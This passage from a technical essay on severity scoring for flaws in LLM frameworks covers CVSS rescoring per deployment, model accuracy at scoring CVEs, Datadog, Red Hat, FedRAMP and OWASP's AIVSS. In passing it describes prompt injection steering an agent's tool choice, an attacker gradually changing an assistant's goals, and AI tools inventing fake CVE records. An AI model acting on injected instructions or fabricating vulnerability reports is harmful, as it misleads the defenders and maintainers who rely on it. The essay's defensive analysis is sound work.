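| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 56.5% | 76.1% |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 55.7% | 78.1% |
| Availability | 39.7% | 51.1% | 68.0% |

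GPT-5 had the best overall accuracy, at 79 per cent, and led on every metric except attack vector, where Gemini 2.5 Flash did better. That accuracy is less impressive for a whole vector, because one wrong metric can change the score. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would get all eight metrics right only about 15 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since errors tend to cluster in badly described flaws.

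All six models were wrong about availability for the same 28.7 per cent of the flaws and about attack complexity for the same 17.9 per cent. Combining their answers raised overall accuracy by only one percentage point, to 79.5 per cent on the test data. Jafarikhah and colleagues conclude that many descriptions lack facts that a scorer needs, such as the required privileges or configuration.

The shared errors fit that conclusion but do not prove it. The researchers treated the published vectors as correct, though some are doubtful. They compiled their list of missing facts partly by asking GPT-4o why it had misclassified a small sample, and a model's explanation of its own error is weak evidence. Today's models are much stronger and would probably read the descriptions better.

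A description can also be entirely false. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports JFrog's finding that 54 of 55 CVE records from one GitHub repository described flaws that AI had invented. Six of these records described supposedly critical flaws in SQLite, a database library that many programs contain. The records still reached the NVD, and one invented flaw had a score of 10. A scorer who works only from the text cannot detect this, because CVSS scoring is based on the assumption that the flaw exists.

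### How much stated assumptions would help

A sentence stating the assumed deployment would remove one common cause of disagreement. NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they may have to assume the worst when a record lacks key information. Some CNAs explain their scoring choices in published FAQs, and their scores often match the NVD's because its analysts can follow the reasoning. For the Keras and PyTorch flaws, a note on whether a person or an online service loads the model file would have settled most of the disagreement over whether the attack vector was Local or Network.

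Longer descriptions alone would achieve little. Zhang and colleagues found that each additional word in a description was associated with about 0.2 per cent lower odds of disagreement, so an average 20-word sentence would lower them by about 4 per cent. Jafarikhah and colleagues found no strong link between description length and the models' accuracy. A sentence that names the deployment should reduce disagreement more than an average one, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Researchers could give two groups of scorers the same library flaws, state the assumed deployment for only one group, and compare how often scorers within each group agree.

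Stated assumptions would not make people apply the metrics correctly. In the runC case, Red Hat and SUSE used the same description and still disagreed about privileges. Participants in the survey by Wunder and colleagues changed their ratings even though the descriptions stayed the same.

The sentence also doesn't help a company whose scanner reads only the number. A developer of scanning software told Stenberg that the CVSS score is often the only severity information a program can reliably extract from a CVE record. The developer had wanted to use curl's own severity levels instead, but found they were missing from MITRE's copy of the data. Scanners would behave differently only if CNAs put the assumed deployment in a standard field of the CVE record and scanner makers compared it with what they know about the customer's system.

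## Scoring the same flaw again for one deployment

FIRST intends a worst-case base score to be a starting point. Anyone who builds or runs an application can check the facts that the library's scorer had to assume, then rescore the flaw. This may take a few minutes for the LangChain template flaw and much longer for others. A mistake can leave a dangerous flaw unfixed.

### Product makers and operators

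Under FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), a company that builds a product containing the library has to re-assess the base metrics. The new base score should hold for every copy of the product.

An operator, who installs and runs the product, leaves the base metrics alone and adds environmental ones. Most of these are modified versions of the base metrics, marked with an M. If an attack on one installation works only locally and needs a user's help, the operator adds MAV:L/MUI:R to the end of the published vector string.

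The published answers stay in the vector string next to the new ones, so an auditor can see what the operator changed. A product maker's vector string contains only the new answers, so a careful maker also quotes the library's vector string and explains the differences.

Facts true of every copy of the product belong in the base metrics, and facts about one installation belong in the environmental metrics. If a program has no feature for receiving files over a network, its maker can change the attack vector to Local. If an operator has put the program behind a firewall, only the operator can adjust the score for it. A company that builds and runs its own chatbot scores both sets of metrics and has to avoid counting one protection twice, for example by lowering confidentiality from High to Low because of a sandbox and later from Low to None for the same reason.

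Operators can also set security requirements, which describe how much the organisation depends on a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. FIRST gives the example of a screen that shows a cafeteria menu, with all three requirements set to Low. In CVSS 3.1, those settings lower a score of 9.8 to 8.0.

### The procedure

FIRST leaves the process to each organisation. For a flaw in an LLM framework, a sensible order is:

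1. Read the stated assumption in the advisory. If there isn't one, infer it from the vector.
2. Check whether the application can call the faulty function, including through other libraries. If it cannot, the score is 0 and the work is done.
3. Trace who controls the data that reaches the function. Include retrieved documents, results from tools and anything a model writes after reading them.
4. Establish which account the process runs under, and which files, keys and networks it can reach.
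5. Change only the metrics for which there is evidence, and keep the published answers for the rest.
6. Record the reasons, the evidence, the application's version and the date.
7. Repeat the check when the application changes.

Searching the application's own code isn't enough in step 2, because the framework may call the faulty function itself, as LangChain did in the storage flaw.

Step 5 requires tests as well as documents. FIRST recommends validating a protection before changing a metric. For example, an intrusion prevention system, which blocks traffic that looks like a known attack, justifies a High attack complexity only if it has a working signature for that flaw. Likewise, a sandbox should be tested by running code inside it that tries to read secrets and open network connections.

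Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop, but it does little against an attacker who runs code in a process that can already read the decrypted files. FIRST is less careful about this when it suggests that an organisation that encrypts all its workstations and servers could lower the confidentiality impact in bulk. It gives better advice shortly afterwards, which is to consider where the protection sits on the attacker's path.

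For step 6, FIRST suggests that an organisation document each change for its auditors and perhaps have a manager sign it off.

### One flaw in five deployments

Suppose an LLM framework has a function that loads saved conversations, and loading a specially written file can make the function run an attacker's commands. The maintainers publish a CVSS version 3.1 score of 9.8 and add, "Scored for a service that loads conversation files from the public." Five applications include the framework.

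| Application | Changed metrics | Impact | Exploitability | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot that loads visitors' files | None | 5.873 | 3.887 | 9.760 | 9.8 |
| The same chatbot in a sandbox that limits the damage | All three impacts Low | 3.373 | 3.887 | 7.260 | 7.3 |
| Tool that automatically loads files from a local folder | Attack vector Local | 5.873 | 2.515 | 8.388 | 8.4 |
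| The same tool, if a user must open the file | Attack vector Local, user interaction Required | 5.873 | 1.835 | 7.708 | 7.8 |
| Program that never calls the function | No possible impact | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The new values come from the version 3.1 formula, with the constants for the changed answers:

```
Impact in the sandbox            = 6.42 × (1 − 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78)         = 3.373
Exploitability, local files      = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85        = 2.515
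Exploitability, user opens file  = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62        = 1.835
```

Reachability makes the largest difference. Finding that the program never calls the function removes 9.8 points, while the sandbox removes 2.5, the restriction to local files removes 1.4, and requiring a user's help removes a further 0.6. Even the hardest attack that version 3.1 can describe, which needs physical access, careful preparation, an administrator's account and a victim's help, scores 6.0 if all three impacts are High.

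Most of the effort should therefore go into step 2, where a mistake also does the most harm. It is hard to prove that a program can never call a function. A month of logs with no calls shows only that nobody triggered the function that month. An operator who can remove the function from the installation has much better evidence, because a colleague can confirm that it is gone.

If the chatbot uses a hosted model, the sandbox score also depends on where the operator keeps the key for sending requests to that model. If the attacker can steal the key from inside the sandbox, the confidentiality impact is probably High and the score is 8.6 instead of 7.3. The operator can prevent this by keeping the key in a separate program that forwards the requests.

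In CVSS 4.0, several small changes can have a larger combined effect. FIRST starts with a flaw scored 9.3 and adds one protection after another. A firewall lowers the score to 8.7, and an intrusion prevention system behind it lowers it to 7.7. If only administrators have access, the attack needs a user's active help, and every impact is Low, the score falls to 1.0. The same changes in version 3.1 give 3.8. The 1.0 is right only if every protection works, so a team that combines this many should test each one.

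### How rescoring fails for LLM applications

#### New tools and data

A lower score reflects the application as it was when someone checked it. Suppose the sandboxed chatbot gets a tool for looking up customers' orders, and the tool's database password is in the sandbox. An attacker who runs code there can now read the orders, so the score rises from 7.3 to 8.6. If the password also lets the attacker change and delete orders, all three impacts are High and the score is 9.8 again.

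Likewise, if a developer connects the local tool to an agent that downloads conversation files from the web and loads them without being asked, a stranger can then attack the tool over a network.

In both cases the framework's version stays the same, so a scanner that compares version numbers will not alert anyone to review the score. It helps to write down the facts that justify the lower score, such as "the sandbox holds no passwords", and to check them whenever someone adds a tool or data source.

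#### Paths through the model

In an ordinary program, an analyst can trace data through the code from where it enters to the faulty function. In an LLM application, the model may choose a tool at runtime and write the tool's input. The analyst may find no line of code that calls the faulty function directly, even though the function is on the model's list of tools.

The analyst cannot reliably trace how input text affects the model's output either. If the model reads anything from outsiders, the safest rule is still to treat its output as hostile, including its choice of tools. This rule will overstate the danger in some applications. A team that wants a lower score should point to ordinary code that limits the model, such as a check that accepts only order numbers.

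#### Teams that benefit from a lower score

The people who know an application best are often the ones who would have to fix it, and a lower score gives them more time. CVSS sets few limits on how they adjust the score. FIRST does not list which protections justify which changes, and leaves those decisions to the organisation or to discussions with its auditor. A team could, in good faith, choose the more favourable reading of each metric and end up with a score that nobody outside the team would accept.

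Someone else should at least review any change that takes a score below a repair threshold. They should also check whether the team ever raises a score, since sometimes it should. For example, a service that passes complex objects to its customers' templates may have much more to lose than GitHub assumed when it scored LangChain's incomplete template repair at 5.3.

### How often context changes the result

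The best-known figure comes from Datadog, which sells tools for monitoring and securing software and studied applications that use them. Its *State of DevSecOps* (2025) reports that only 18 per cent of library flaws with a critical base score were still critical after the company added information about each service and flaw. *State of DevSecOps* (2026) reports the same share.

The company made its adjustments with version 3.1's temporal and environmental metrics. The last column below applies each rule separately to a typical 9.8.

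| What Datadog found | What it changed | New score |
|---|---|---|
| The service is not in production | All three impacts Low | 7.3 |
| The service is not exposed to the internet | Attack vector Local | 8.4 |
| The estimated chance of exploitation (EPSS) is below 1 per cent | Attack complexity High | 8.1 |
| A public exploit exists | Exploit code at the proof-of-concept stage | 9.3 |
| No public exploit exists | Exploit code unproven | 9.0 |

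Any one of the first three findings lowers a 9.8 below critical, so the 18 per cent depends heavily on Datadog's rules. The EPSS rule is the weakest, because attackers may ignore a flaw that is very easy to exploit, and their lack of interest does not make the attack complex. The production rule is also doubtful for AI software, since a developer's test machine may hold valuable keys. FIRST recommends Adjacent, not Local, for a system on a secure network, but that would give 8.8, also below critical.

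Datadog did not adjust scores for whether an application calls the faulty function. Doing so would probably have lowered more of them. The results also varied widely between programming languages. In .NET libraries, 98 per cent of critical flaws dropped out of the critical band, compared with 51 per cent in PHP libraries. The overall figure may therefore be a poor guide to LLM frameworks, most of which are written in Python.

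The closest academic evidence on reachability in LLM applications is the study by Liu and colleagues, in which two thirds of the applications withstood the attacks. The study doesn't show how many of those never called the faulty function and how many had some other protection.

### Red Hat's product scores

Red Hat scores flaws in open-source software based on how it packages and uses that software. Its policy lists reasons its scores differ from other vendors', including the software's version, how Red Hat compiled it and how it is deployed. Sometimes a product contains the faulty code but attackers cannot exploit it there. Red Hat generally considers its scores more accurate than the NVD's, because the NVD publishes one score that isn't specific to any product. That is reasonable for Red Hat's customers, though the company also benefits when its products look safer.

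For example, Red Hat labels the PyNcclPipe flaw in vLLM Moderate, partly because of its products' default settings, while OSV lists the flaw at 9.8. Under the CVSS rules, a default setting alone would not justify a lower base score for the product if customers can turn the feature on. A customer who has turned it on should return to the original worst-case assumption.

Red Hat's score is sometimes higher than the NVD's. Red Hat gives the Keras flaw CVE-2025-9905 an 8.6 and the NVD gives it a 7.3, but the two disagree about the attack itself, so customers can infer little from the higher score about how Red Hat packages Keras.

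Red Hat also reports whether individual products are affected. For another vLLM flaw, CIRCL's *CVE-2026-27893 (GCVE-0-2026-27893)* has separate entries for Red Hat's OpenShift AI and AI Inference Server, and lists particular builds of OpenShift AI 3.3 as unaffected. This information is more useful to an operator than a slightly different score, but it covers only what Red Hat supplies, since Red Hat cannot know which tools a customer will connect to the model.

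### FedRAMP's rules for cloud services

Some organisations have stopped basing repair deadlines on CVSS. In June 2026 CISA directed US federal agencies to prioritise flaws by four factors: whether a flaw is publicly exposed, whether attackers have used it, whether they can automate the attack, and its technical impact. In response, FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, brought new rules forward by about six months. They become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027.

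FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires providers to judge each flaw in the context of their own service. They decide whether attackers could probably exploit it and whether an attack could reach it from the internet. They also rate the potential harm to government customers from N1, for minimal effects, to N5, for debilitating effects on more than one agency. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise.

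FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) uses these answers to set recommended deadlines. Within the deadline, the provider should fix the flaw or at least reduce the potential harm to a lower rating. For services in Class C, which have the second-shortest deadlines of the four classes, they are:

| Potential harm | Likely exploitable and reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable but not reachable from the internet | Not likely exploitable |
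|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

As in the five-deployment example, whether an attack is possible at all matters most. The time allowed for an N4 flaw doubles if the flaw can't be reached from the internet, and is multiplied by 16 if it is unlikely to be exploitable. Endor Labs, which sells reachability analysis, explains in *FedRAMP 2026 vulnerability rules make reachability a requirement* that "likely exploitable" means an attacker could realistically succeed during normal operation. A flaw in a function that the service never calls would not qualify.

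FedRAMP's definition of reachability suits LLM applications well. A flaw counts as reachable from the internet if data from the internet can trigger it, even when the vulnerable machine has no internet connection. FedRAMP cites Log4Shell, which attackers could trigger on a company's internal systems by sending text that a public server passed on. An internal assistant that reads customers' emails is reachable in the same way. Datadog's rule could miss such a case, because it changes the attack vector to Local for any service that is not itself exposed.

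A provider can stop treating a flaw as reachable if it blocks the dangerous data before that data reaches the flawed component. This works for a malformed file that a program can recognise and reject. The argument is much less convincing for prompt injection, because no filter reliably recognises every hostile instruction.

Providers still make these judgements about their own services under the rules, so the conflict of interest remains. FedRAMP agrees that most flaws found by scanners are unlikely to be exploitable, but warns that providers who decide this without careful thought are more likely to suffer an attack, and that reckless or deliberate misjudgements will count against their certification. It also recommends automatically checking samples of new or significantly changed components, which should catch some of the changes that make an old assessment wrong.

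### OWASP's AIVSS

Most rescoring lowers a worst-case score. The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from the software security non-profit OWASP, instead starts with a CVSS score and raises it if the vulnerable software is an AI agent. Huang's *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026) dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026, and Spektion, a security vendor, still described it as the current version in mid-2026.

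OWASP argues that an agent can turn a modest flaw into a serious one. If attackers can insert commands into the database queries of a simple reporting tool, they may steal data. An agent with the same flaw might also interpret the data and email it to a competitor.

The scorer gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten traits:

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through ordinary language
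- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- decisions that are hard to trace
- memory that lasts between sessions
- the ability to take on different identities
- work with other agents
- the ability to change its own instructions or code

With B for the CVSS version 4.0 base score and F for the sum of the ten ratings, the formula is:

```
Uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T
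AIVSS  = (B + Uplift) × M
```

T is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed description exists, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The default is 0.97. M is 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong and tested.

| OWASP's example | CVSS score (B) | Sum of traits (F) | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker makes an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
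| An employee corrupts the database on which an agent relies | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| An attacker gradually changes an assistant's goals | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

When most of the score comes from the agent's traits, OWASP recommends limiting the agent rather than focusing on the underlying flaw. If the assistant's team removed its long-term memory and stopped it from acting without approval, the sum of its traits would fall from 6.5 to 5.0 and the score from 7.1 to 5.9. OWASP also tells teams to reassess an agent when they add a tool, model, memory store or outside connection.

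In that example, however, OWASP mistakenly rates user interaction as Active on the grounds that the attacker has to talk to the assistant. The attacker's own actions do not count, so the rating should be None. That would raise the base score, so 2.1 is too low for this flaw.

The formula also brings the scores of flaws in the same agent closer together. For an agent with a trait sum of 9.0 and the default T, it shrinks the gap between any two CVSS scores by 87 per cent. Scores of 5.3 and 9.8 become 9.4 and 10.0, both critical. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, which the formula raises to between 7.1 and 10.0. A team deciding which flaw in its agent to repair first would usually learn more from the CVSS scores.

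Scoring a flaw again for one deployment may count some traits twice. In the 9.4 example, OWASP has already rated the impacts High because the agent can run code and is connected to internal tools. It then raises the score because the agent has powerful tools and works with other agents. The same problem would arise with many framework flaws, because a scorer who follows FIRST's rule has already assumed a dangerous application.

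Strong protections can reduce the score by at most a third. OWASP chose this limit by consensus, reasoning that no protection can fully control an unpredictable agent, and calls it provisional. The limit may be fair for a prompt filter, but it seems too pessimistic for a sandbox that cuts the agent off from everything valuable.

The most serious problem for rescoring is that the formula has no exception for a CVSS score of 0. If an agent with a trait sum of 9.0 contains a faulty function that it can never call, the formula gives 8.7, or 5.8 with strong protections. An assessor would probably notice that this makes no sense, but software that applied the formula automatically would output the score anyway. Teams that use AIVSS should therefore first check whether the agent can reach the flaw, and calculate an AIVSS score only if it can.
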